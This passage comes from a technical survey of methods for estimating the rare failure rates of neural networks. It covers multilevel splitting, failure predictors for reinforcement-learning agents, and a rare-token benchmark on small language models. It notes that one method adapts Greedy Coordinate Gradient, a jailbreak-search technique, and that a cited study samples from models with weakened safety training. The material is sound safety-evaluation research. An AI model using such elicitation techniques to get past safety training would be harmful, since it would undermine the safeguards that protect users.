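3. Discard the other 9,000 images and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Propose a small random change to each copy. Accept it if the new image is still in the neighbourhood and still scores at or above the threshold, and otherwise keep the old image. Do this 1,000 times for each copy.
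5. Return to step 2 with the new images, and stop when the threshold reaches 0.

The random moves in step 4 spread the copies out, so they resemble fresh draws from the part of the neighbourhood above the threshold. Without these moves, the sample would soon consist of a few images repeated thousands of times.

Suppose the thresholds come out at −9, −7, −5, −3, −1 and 0, and a tenth of the images pass each one. The estimate is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. If 30% of the images passed the last threshold instead of 10%, the estimate would be three in a million.

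If the moved copies were as good as independent draws, each factor of 1/10 would have a relative error of 3%, and the product of six would have an error of about 7%. The six rounds take about 60 million runs of the network, mostly for the random moves, compared with about 190 million for naive sampling at the same accuracy. This reduction is modest, but for a probability of 10⁻¹², the method needs twelve rounds, or 120 million runs, while naive sampling would need about 10¹⁴.

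If no bad inputs exist, the threshold may approach 0 without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report a probability of zero. A reported zero does not prove that the network is safe, but an estimate above zero always comes with actual examples of failure.

### How well splitting worked

The best test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already settled 500 questions about this network, finding that bad inputs existed for 172 of them. Splitting gave the right answer every time. Naive sampling with ten billion draws per question found no bad inputs for eight of the 172, which suggests that those eight had probabilities below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds and a typical naive run took 3 minutes.

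Webb and colleagues then tested networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour photographs. For the largest network, which had about two million parameters, each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with an hour for naive sampling. The two methods agreed wherever the event was common enough for naive sampling to measure.

They also tracked a digit classifier during extra training meant to protect it against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The training made mistakes rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3, mistakes became more common again after about 20 passes through the data. A yes-or-no test could easily have missed this. The floor in this experiment was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

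Nobody can check a probability that small by brute force. Even on the car network, naive sampling gave accurate ground truth only down to about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Below that, the evidence for the estimates is that 30 repeated runs gave almost the same result and that the estimates settled down as the number of random moves increased. Splitting could still have missed a region, as in the two-sided bell-curve example. If some failing images are surrounded by images with low scores, splitting will discard the surrounding images at an early threshold, and small moves will rarely find the region again.

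Images with more pixels also needed more random moves. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure suits inputs that arise by chance. If an attacker chooses the input, the distance to the nearest bad image may matter more than the share of bad images.

Researchers still use splitting, including on the activations of language models. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies a version with preset thresholds to simulations of communication networks. When a simulation crosses a threshold, the program saves the simulation's state and restarts several copies from there. Later random events make the copies diverge, so the program doesn't need artificial moves to separate them.

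### Learning from weaker agents

Splitting needs a score that rises as failure approaches, but Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind worked with a yes-or-no signal of failure. Their two agents were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. One drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body, starting from a random standing pose, and failed if the body fell over.

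The typical driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes (single runs of the simulation). The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Testing it for as many episodes as it had trained on would produce only two or three falls, far too few to learn which poses are dangerous.

But the agent had fallen much more often earlier in its training, and the training records contained those falls. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network, a failure predictor f(x), on these records. It estimates the probability of failure from the starting condition x, the stage of training, and, for the humanoid, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often, and used the last 150,000 driving episodes and the last 200,000 humanoid episodes.

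To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one the predictor rated most dangerous, and repeated this until the agent failed. Running the predictor takes far less computation than simulating an episode.

To estimate the failure probability, they used the predictor to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling. The same starting pose can end well or badly, because the agent and the simulator can both behave randomly. If f(x) is the true chance of failure from x, the variance is lowest when

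q(x) is proportional to p(x) √f(x).

They drew a start from D, kept it with probability √f(x), and ran the agent on the starts they kept. They then weighted each failure in proportion to 1/√f(x). Because of the square root, a start that is 100 times as dangerous as another is only 10 times as likely to be kept.

The table shows how many episodes each task took. An estimate counts as reliable here if it is within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time.

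| Task | Goal | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Driving | Reliable estimate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Humanoid | Reliable estimate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

For the humanoid, finding a failure took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The ground truth for the estimates came from 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes.

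Estimating the failure rate saves fewer episodes than searching for a failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure. Suppose 1% of poses are hard and lead to a fall once in 1,000 episodes, while the other 99% lead to one once in 10 million. A search limited to the hard poses finds a fall after about 1,000 episodes on average, compared with 99,000 for naive sampling. An estimator with a perfect predictor needs only about 25 times fewer episodes than naive sampling. It has to run half of them on the easy poses, because a fall there would otherwise get a very large weight in the estimate.

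Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so those tests could not rank the 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Taking the last version would have been a poor strategy, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

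### Do weak and strong agents fail in the same places?

The method assumes that they do, at least roughly. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that splits into two factors,

f(x, agent) = g(x) × h(agent),

where g is the difficulty of the start and h is the weakness of the agent. An agent that fails 100 times as often provides examples for learning g 100 times as fast. The predictor may badly misjudge h for the final agent, but this does no harm, because multiplying f by a constant leaves the proposal distribution unchanged.

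If the final agent fails from starts that weaker agents handled well, the test will rarely sample those starts, because the predictor rates them as low risk. The estimate will then usually be too low, but occasionally a sampled failure will get a huge weight. The agreement with ground truth shows that this was not a serious problem in the two tasks. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues designed the humanoid predictor to assign higher risk to poses unlike any in its data. They also suggest running naive sampling alongside and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

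Later results suggest that failures only partly carry over from one agent to another. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares predictors trained on the agent under test with predictors trained on other agents. These other agents were different versions of the tested agent or used different algorithms, so they were not necessarily weaker. Predictors are scored by average precision, which is 1 if the predictor ranks every start that leads to failure above every safe one.

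| Task | Trained on two other agents | Trained on the tested agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three predators chase prey | 0.081 and 0.074 | 0.151 |
| Three agents reach landmarks without colliding | 0.119 and 0.306 | 0.668 |
| Two-legged walker crosses rough ground | 0.182 and 0.123 | 0.214 |

Further training on 150,000 tests of the actual agent raised the first predictor in each row to 0.156, 0.592 and 0.267, closing most or all of the gap. But a predictor is supposed to make so many tests unnecessary. Yang and colleagues also tried blending all three predictors and adjusting their weights, which reached 0.146, 0.541 and 0.223 after only 10,000 tests. However, one of the three had already been trained on the tested agent, and the method succeeded largely by giving that predictor most of the weight. A tester with a new agent would not normally have such a predictor.

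Predictors can also be weak on the training history they come from. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, built a tool called Indago on the same idea as Uesato and colleagues. On training episodes it had not seen, their predictor for a car-parking agent caught only 17% of the failures, and 24% of its alarms were correct. For a humanoid agent, the figures were 48% and 62%. This was still good enough for search. Indago, which gradually alters a starting condition to raise the predicted risk, found 50% more failures than the search method of Uesato and colleagues. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, then added a reward for starting conditions unlike those already chosen, and found up to 83% more distinct failures than Indago in a driving task. Indago had therefore been missing whole kinds of failure,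 which would be a more serious fault in an estimator than in a search tool.

*ReAP* (2026) reports better transfer for robots, but its predictor does a different job. It monitors a robot and warns of failure during a run. When trained on one robot-control network and used to monitor another, it scored 0.746, compared with 0.780 when trained on the network it monitored. With the two networks swapped, the scores were 0.629 and 0.701.

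Another weakness of training records is that they cover only the training conditions. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) re-examined a vehicle controller with a reported success rate of 90.11%. The rate was 18.7% with other starting states, weather and settings, and 16.9% when the vehicle also had to be able to recover. A predictor trained on the original records would have had little information about these failures.

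### Searching the final system directly

Some newer methods avoid the assumption by searching the system under test itself, using a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no signal. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in simulation. They added random errors to the truck's position estimate for a vehicle cutting in ahead of it. 2,000 ordinary runs produced no collisions, which by the 3/n rule puts the collision rate below about 0.15%.

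They then tried two search methods, each with 1,000 training runs. Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to choose errors that cause a collision, with a bonus for likely errors. It caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 test runs, but the errors were very improbable and the collisions tended to be similar. The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, resembles splitting. It keeps the 30% of error sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on them, and draws new sequences from the model. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied, and the errors behind them were far more likely. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked in time.

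Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash, because Warner and colleagues did not reweight the runs to recover the original distribution. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) includes this reweighting. Its method learns several proposal distributions at once and pushes them apart so that they cover different kinds of failure. It needs no initial examples of failure, and it accurately estimated very small probabilities on a set of engineering reliability problems.

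*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the idea of learning from a less reliable version to language models. It uses versions of a model with weakened safety training as proposal distributions, because they produce the rare behaviour more often. As with the humanoid, the estimate becomes unreliable if the weakened versions seldom fail in some way that accounts for much of the original model's risk.

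## The rare-token experiment: fitted distributions against targeted search

The tests of image classifiers and simulated agents worked by finding real failures. Extrapolating from a distribution fitted to ordinary runs doesn't require a failing input, but it is riskier. Wu and Hilton compared two methods of each kind on small language models.

### The task

The experiment used three transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer turns each input token into a vector of numbers. Each layer moves information between token positions and then processes each position separately. Finally, the network multiplies the last position's activation vector by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The models had 1, 2 and 4 layers. All had activation vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens,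 and their developers had trained them on web text and code.

Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions:

| Name | Length in tokens | Typical input |
|---|---|---|
| hex | 33 | A random hexadecimal string |
| camel | 33 | Word fragments that start with a capital letter, as in Python code |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, ending in a colon |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, starting with "if" |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation |
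| english | 26 | English words and punctuation |
| spanish | 25 | Spanish words and word fragments |
| icl | 29 | "A for American R for Return" and so on, ending with a random letter and "for" |

Each distribution draws every token independently, so an "english" input is a jumble of common words, not a sentence. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on the first four distributions and ran them on the last four only after the methods were final. The results were similar on both sets.

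To measure the ground truth, they ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution and counted how often each token had the highest logit. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A target behaviour might be that the model's top choice after 25 random Spanish tokens is "tree". On the hex inputs, two of the models had only 159 and 135 tokens in that probability range. The ground truth is imprecise for the rarest targets. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ has the highest logit on only about four of the sampled inputs, which gives a standard error of 48% by Parulekar and Liu's calculation.

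Each method had a budget of 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs to estimate a target's probability. If that probability is 10⁻⁷, naive sampling has a 0.65% chance of producing the target even once within this budget.

### Fitting a bell curve to the margin

The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), looks at how far the target token usually is from winning. If M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x, the margin is

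Δ(x) = M_t(x) − the highest logit of any token.

The margin is 0 if the target wins and negative otherwise. GLD treats it as normally distributed, estimates its mean μ and standard deviation σ from random runs, and calculates the chance that a draw from this normal distribution is at least 0. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation 2.4, then 0 is five standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

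In practice, Wu and Hilton used a more flexible formula:

estimate = exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c.

When a = 1/√2 and ε and c are both zero, the formula gives the height of a bell curve, up to a constant factor. In the tail, this height shrinks at nearly the same rate as the probability. For each input distribution, the researchers used the targets' true probabilities to choose the four constants that gave the best score over all the targets. They intended GLD only as a simple baseline.

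### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the observed values directly instead of fitting a curve to them. It splits each activation into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and recombines parts from different inputs.

Suppose the target wins whenever the two parts add up to at least 10, and four runs give the pairs (6, 1), (2, 5), (1, 2) and (3, 0). None of the four sums reaches 10. But if any first part can occur with any second part, there are 16 combinations, and one of them, 6 + 5, reaches 10, so the estimate is 1/16.

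On a real model, the method works as follows.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record v, the activation vector just before the unembedding matrix.
2. Whiten the activations by computing u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where μ is now the mean activation and AAᵀ is the covariance matrix. The components of u are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
3. Choose a direction d, and split each u into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b = u − a.
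4. Combine every a with every b, and count how often the target token has the highest logit.

The estimate is the share of winning combinations:

(number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ makes the target win) / n².

With 65,536 runs there are 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the runs behind the ground truth. For any given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, because the target's lead over each rival token changes linearly with a. QLD can therefore sort the a's once and quickly look up how many fall into each interval, instead of checking every combination. Most of the computation goes into the original 65,536 runs.

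The choice of d determines how much the recombination helps. Suppose a target has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and wins when a and b both have unusual values, each of which occurs about once in 32,000 runs. The sample will contain about two of each, which make four winning combinations out of 4.3 billion, so the estimate will be about 10⁻⁹. If the target instead requires a value of a that occurs once in ten million runs and a value of b that occurs once in a hundred, the sample will almost certainly contain no suitable a, and the estimate will be zero.

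Wu and Hilton therefore wanted a direction for which a and b are close to independent and contribute about equally to whether the target wins. After trying several, they chose the direction of the shortest whitened vector that makes the target win. If the activations were normally distributed, this vector would be the most likely activation given that the target wins.

QLD grew out of an unsuccessful attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. Hilton recalled in 2025 that the Gaussian body of the distribution did not capture the tails. The attempt was still useful because the Gaussian model allowed the team to split the logits into two pieces.

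Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, describes two other attempts that used Gaussian approximations. The first modelled one of QLD's two parts as Gaussian, which gives an estimate above zero even if none of the combinations gives the target token the highest logit, but it did worse than plain QLD. The second tried to calculate the means and covariances of the activations layer by layer. It also worked badly, because the real activations were far from Gaussian, especially when the input distribution had few possible values.

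### Two targeted searches

The other two methods are forms of importance sampling, so each needs a proposal distribution that makes the model output the target token more often without moving too far from D. Both use gradients to build this distribution. The gradient of the target's logit shows roughly how much the logit would change if any one token in the input were replaced with any other token in the vocabulary. A 30-token input has about 1.4 million such substitutions. Testing each one would take a separate run of the model, but a single backward pass, the calculation used to train networks, approximates the effects of all of them.

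Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) adjusts each position separately. If D gives token x a probability of pᵢ(x) at position i, the proposal gives it the probability

qᵢ(x), proportional to pᵢ(x) · exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

The score sᵢ(x) is the average gradient for token x at position i, over inputs drawn from the proposal. The constant T, called a temperature, controls how far the proposal moves from D. (It is unrelated to the temperature used to sample a model's output.) Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1% at some position and a score 4 points higher than all the others. The proposal raises its probability to 5.2% when T = 1, but only to 0.7% when T = 2.

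The proposal and the scores depend on each other, so ITGIS updates them in turn. It starts with all scores at zero, which makes the proposal equal to D. It then draws a batch of inputs, uses their gradients to update the scores, and draws the next batch from the new proposal. The scores are a moving average in which recent batches count most. Each batch also gives an importance-sampling estimate of the target's probability, and ITGIS averages these estimates to get its final answer.

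ITGIS can make a combination of tokens more likely only by making each token more likely separately. Wu and Hilton give the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens of the input are the same. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely in those positions, no token is better than any other on average, so the scores are all equal. The proposal then stays at D, and ITGIS does no better than naive sampling.

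Metropolis-Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. Its proposal is

q(x), proportional to p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T),

which favours every input with a high target logit, whatever combination of tokens causes it. Drawing from q directly is impractical, because computing its probabilities would require the target's logit on every possible input. MHIS therefore uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from such a distribution with a random walk:

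1. Start with a random input from D.
2. Pick a random position and compute the gradient of the target's logit there.
3. Suggest a replacement token, favouring tokens that are common under D and have a high gradient.
4. Accept or reject the replacement at random, with a probability that depends on how much it changes q(x).
5. Return to step 2. After many rounds, discard the early inputs and keep the later ones as the sample.

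The acceptance rule also corrects for the bias in step 3, so in the long run the walk visits each input in proportion to q(x). In the simplest case, where the old and new tokens are equally common and the suggestion is as likely as its reverse, MHIS always accepts a replacement that raises the target's logit. In this case, with T = 1, it accepts 37% of replacements that lower the logit by 1. These backward steps help the walk move between different kinds of successful input, although the walk can still get stuck. In the example of two matching tokens, it has to break one matching pair before it can form another.

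Wu and Hilton adapted steps 2 and 3 from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. In principle, they could convert any other method of finding failures the same way if they could calculate the weights p(x)/q(x).

For MHIS, the weight is Z · exp(−M_t(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) under D. Z is unknown, but MHIS can estimate it from the same sample. The estimate of the target's probability then simplifies to a ratio:

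(sum of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over sampled inputs where the target wins) / (the same sum over all sampled inputs).

According to Wu, the method of estimating Z made little difference, because most of the error came from elsewhere. MHIS also exceeded the budget of 65,536 samples, using about 98,000.

The budget of 65,536 runs applies to each target separately for ITGIS and MHIS, which have to start again each time because their proposal depends on the target. GLD and QLD can reuse the same runs for all targets. Searching for all 256 targets on one model and distribution therefore takes about 17 million runs. Naive sampling with that many runs would produce about 170 hits for a target with a probability of 10⁻⁵ and 17 for one at 10⁻⁶. The searches are most useful to someone who cares about a few specific events, or about much rarer ones.

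### Scoring the estimates

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura-Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the truth and the estimate. If p now stands for the true probability of a target and q for the estimate,

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

| Estimate | p/q | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times too low | 100 | 94.4 |
| 10 times too low | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2 times too low | 2 | 0.31 |
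| Exact | 1 | 0 |
| 2 times too high | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 10 times too high | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 times too high | 0.01 | 3.6 |

A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7 whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, so the more common targets do not dominate the average. A tenfold overestimate gives a loss of only 1.4.

The Itakura-Saito loss is also proper. Suppose the evidence leaves two equally likely values for the true probability, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is their average, 5.05 × 10⁻⁷, which is the actual chance of the event given this uncertainty. An alternative score, the squared difference between the logarithms of p and q, treats underestimates and overestimates alike but is not proper. In this example it would favour an estimate of 10⁻⁷, about five times too low. Wu and Hilton repeated their comparison with this score and got qualitatively the same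 results.

An estimate of zero has an infinite Itakura-Saito loss, and the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each estimate x before scoring it, replacing it with

axᶜ + b.

The constant b turns zeros into a small positive number, while a and c correct errors of scale. For each method and input distribution, they chose the constants that minimised the loss. GLD already had fitted constants in its formula. To guard against overfitting, they used leave-one-out cross-validation, scoring each target with constants fitted to the other targets.

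Naive sampling returns zero for nearly every target, so after this adjustment it gives nearly every target the same estimate. Wu and Hilton used the best constant estimate as their baseline. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the best constant would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and its average loss would be 2.4.

### Search wins

Averaged over the eight distributions, both search methods beat QLD, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than the constant guess, even though its formula had four constants fitted to the true answers, so the number of standard deviations between a target's average margin and zero was a poor guide to how often the target won. Hilton's remark about the Gaussian body and the tails explains this result. The bell curve describes ordinary runs, but these targets win on inputs unlike those in ordinary runs.

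QLD also used only ordinary runs, and its better result shows that these runs contain some usable information about events thousands of times rarer. But Wu and Hilton found that QLD stopped improving as they added more samples. Extra samples reduce random error, but they cannot correct the error from treating two related parts as independent.

Of the two search methods, ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because a larger model is harder to approximate with a linear function and responds more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores. If they are right, ITGIS should fall further behind on modern models, which can have more than a hundred layers. But the experiment tested only three models, with at most four layers, so the evidence for this trend is weak. MHIS also did better on the hex and icl distributions, while ITGIS did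 much better on spanish.

A method whose estimates were always 1,000 times too high would get a nearly perfect score, because the fitted calibration formula would divide them by 1,000. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method's estimates follow the true probabilities across targets, rather than whether any single estimate is right. A developer worried about one dangerous behaviour would not have hundreds of similar behaviours with known probabilities to calibrate on. Parulekar and Liu raise this objection in their reanalysis, where the uncalibrated searches often returned zero for the rarest targets.

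### How far the result carries over

The target behaviours were unrealistically simple. Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, points out that a developer who feared a particular token could just block it with a filter. The behaviours developers worry about are more likely to involve long outputs or a series of actions in the outside world.

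The experiment also drew each input token independently, whereas each word in a real prompt depends on the words before it. ITGIS cannot work without independent tokens, because it adjusts a separate distribution for each position. MHIS relies on them to generate candidate replacements with little computation. GLD and QLD need only sample inputs, so they would work unchanged on ordinary text. The Alignment Research Center suggests generating inputs with a second language model and adapting ITGIS and MHIS to it.

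The comparison may also understate what search can do. The centre calls its two search methods relatively simple and says more advanced ones, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better. It did not try these because it was more interested in methods that fit a distribution to activations. It also did not test multilevel splitting, which had worked on image classifiers.

However, extrapolation later beat importance sampling in Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They studied full answers from a model with 4 billion parameters, and extrapolated from less safe versions of that model instead of from a fitted distribution of logits.

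### Training a model to lower the estimate

A developer who can estimate the probability of a failure could also train the model to reduce the estimate. The usual remedy for rare failures is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and add them to its training data. Wu and Hilton argue that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, so training against estimated probabilities generalises that method.

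To see why, suppose the model samples its output, so that it produces the target behaviour on input x with probability e(x), the elicitation probability. (If the model always takes the top token, the result is a plain yes or no, which a small change in the weights usually leaves unchanged, so gradients give no guidance.) The importance-sampling estimate is the average of

[p(x)/q(x)] · e(x)

over inputs x drawn from the proposal. A training step that reduces this average will lower e(x) on the sampled inputs, and inputs on which the model almost never fails will have almost no influence. In effect, the developer is searching for failing inputs and training on them. The factor p(x)/q(x) adds a preference for failures that are more likely under D, which ordinary adversarial training lacks.

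This also means training on an importance-sampling estimate has the main weakness of adversarial training. Models trained to resist one search method often remain vulnerable to inputs that another method finds. An estimate from QLD could provide a different training signal, because it can be above zero even when no sampled input has produced the target behaviour. A developer could then train against combinations of activations that have never occurred in testing. Wu and Hilton proposed this as a reason to develop better methods of the same type.

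An existing technique, latent adversarial training, is a step in this direction. It searches for changes to a model's activations, rather than its input, that would cause a bad output, and trains the model to behave well despite them. The Alignment Research Center compares this to sampling from a simple model of activations, where each sample is an observed activation plus Gaussian noise.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) has since developed the search-based approach for cases where the randomness is in the model's answers. In standard reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training lowers the probability of those that receive a low reward. As bad answers become rarer, fewer of them appear in training, so there are fewer chances to lower their probability further.

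Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second language model to keep producing the bad answers. It aims to generate each answer with a probability proportional to

(the main model's probability of the answer) · exp(−β × reward),

where β controls the emphasis on low rewards. This has the same form as the MHIS proposal, with a low reward in place of a high target logit. Training then directly lowers the main model's probability of these answers, alongside the usual training for high reward. They trained the second model to cover as many kinds of bad answer as possible, because the method cannot directly suppress a kind that the second model never produces.

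In one experiment, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens. The completions were short enough for Zhao and colleagues to calculate exactly the total probability of a list of offensive words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. The new method kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. The new method needs two sets of samples per training step, so the researchers gave it half as many steps to keep the comparison fair.

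### Why pursue methods that need no failing input

A year after the original paper, Hilton said the search methods were still ahead. The Alignment Research Center nevertheless works mainly on the alternative because it wants guarantees about a model's worst behaviour, and a search gives none if the failing inputs are too hard to find. In an extreme case, such as a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input, finding them is practically impossible even though their probability is easy to estimate.

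The benchmark favoured search because the failing inputs were jumbles of common tokens, and the gradient of the target's logit helped identify which tokens to change. A search might have much less guidance if the model misbehaves only in elaborate and unfamiliar circumstances.

QLD is at best a first step towards the methods the centre wants. It uses only the activations just before the output, and it still estimates their distribution from samples. The searches arguably use more of the network's internals, since they compute gradients through every layer. Hilton hopes for methods that analyse the intermediate layers too. Such a method might detect that a harmful output occurs whenever three particular neurons are active together, and include that possibility in its estimate, even if nobody knows what input would activate any of them.

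## The rare-token experiment repeated with a different score

In the rare-token experiment, the two search methods (ITGIS and MHIS) beat QLD, which recombines parts of activations. But Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every estimate with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer estimating a rare failure would not know.

Parulekar and Liu therefore scored the raw estimates with a new loss, which stays finite when an estimate is zero, unlike Itakura-Saito loss. They kept the same three models, eight input distributions and range of target probabilities, but left out the bell-curve method, GLD. They also fixed an error in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's results. Their own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), is designed to avoid both the searches' zero estimates and QLD's assumption that uncorrelated parts of an activation are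 independent.

### Splitting on activations

Multilevel splitting worked on images because a program can change an image by tiny amounts. It can't do this with text, where the smallest change replaces a whole token. GA-AMLS instead changes the model's final activation vector, whose 512 numbers can vary smoothly. The score of an activation is the target's margin:

s = logit of the target token − highest logit of any other token.

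The network outputs the target when s reaches 0. Computing s for a new activation requires only the network's last two operations, rescaling and multiplication by the unembedding matrix, so the earlier layers do not have to run again.

Splitting also requires a way to calculate how likely each changed activation is. Webb and colleagues chose a uniform distribution over images, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of a language model's activations, so GA-AMLS assumes one. It whitens the activations and treats each of the 512 resulting components as an independent draw from Student's t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

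1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs, and record and whiten the activations.
2. Start with 2,000 of these activations and compute their scores.
3. Set a threshold that 40% of them reach, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy 900 times, rejecting any move that takes its score below the threshold.
5. Return to step 3 until the threshold reaches 0, then multiply the surviving shares together.

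Each round multiplies the estimate by about 0.4, so a probability of 10⁻⁵ takes about 13 rounds and 10⁻⁹ about 23.

The moves in step 4 use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). If u is the whitened activation, the proposed move is

new u = u + h · g(u) + √(2h) · random noise,

where h sets the step size and g(u) is the gradient of the logarithm of the assumed density. For this t-distribution, the gradient for a component with value u is −6u/(5 + u²), which pulls the component back towards its average of 0. At u = 10 the pull is 0.57, whereas a standard normal curve would give a pull of 10. The heavier tail therefore lets an activation stay extreme if the target requires it. The gradient contains no information about the target token. It keeps the activations typical of the input distribution while the rising thresholds drive them towards the target. As in MHIS, an accept-or-reject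 rule corrects the moves so that in the long run they follow the assumed distribution.

The gradient helped. In tuning, the best versions with purely random moves had a median loss 2.10 times that of the best gradient-guided versions, even though they made twice as many moves.

### How much the assumed tail matters

The same tuning runs compared the t-distribution with a normal curve. They used 100 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which naive sampling can measure with modest compute. The versions that assumed a normal curve had a median loss 5.12 times higher than otherwise identical versions that assumed a t-distribution. This is direct evidence that the choice of tail affects the estimates, even for events that are not especially rare.

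The effect can be much larger for rarer events. Parulekar and Liu took 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions, ran GA-AMLS on the two-layer model, and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. The results for the hex distribution (random hexadecimal strings) were as follows.

| Assumed distribution of each component | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
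| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom (heaviest tail) | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Normal | 92% |

There were only 12 tokens, so 8% is one token and 92% is eleven. The exact percentages mean little, but the trend is clear. The choice of curve made little difference on the other two distributions, colon and english. An analyst could test a normal curve on english inputs, see no problem, and then get nearly every estimate badly wrong on hex.

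GA-AMLS, like QLD, assumes independence, but among all 512 components of an activation rather than between two parts of it. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this, but point out that their assumption is an explicit formula, which an analyst can replace. They tried a joint t-distribution, in which the components share a random scale and so tend to be extreme together. For example, with 5 degrees of freedom, two given components both exceed 5 about 126 times in a million under the joint t-distribution, compared with about 4 times in a million under independent t-distributions. On hex, the joint version eliminated the one remaining severe underestimate, which is encouraging, but this improvement involves only one token.

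*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) reports that many modern language models have a few last-layer components that take extreme values on most inputs and push the model towards frequent words. For any other token to score highest, the remaining components must together outweigh these few, which is a reason to expect joint extremes to matter.

### A loss with adjustable asymmetry

The new loss, called Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss, is another of the proper scores defined by a weight function. Its weight at probability level t is (t + ε)^(−α), so an estimate q of a true probability p gets the penalty

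∫ |t − p| (t + ε)^(−α) dt, over all t between p and q.

The weight is largest near zero. An underestimate covers smaller values of t than an overestimate, so raising α increases the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. To average over many targets, Parulekar and Liu multiply each penalty by p^(α − 2 − γ). When γ = 0, this cancels the effect of the target's rarity, and a tenfold error receives about the same penalty at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. The table gives the penalty for a tenfold error with γ and ε both set to 0.

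| α | 10 times too low | 10 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.41 | 40.5 |
| 1 (close to KL divergence for rare events) | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 (Itakura-Saito loss) | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.41 |

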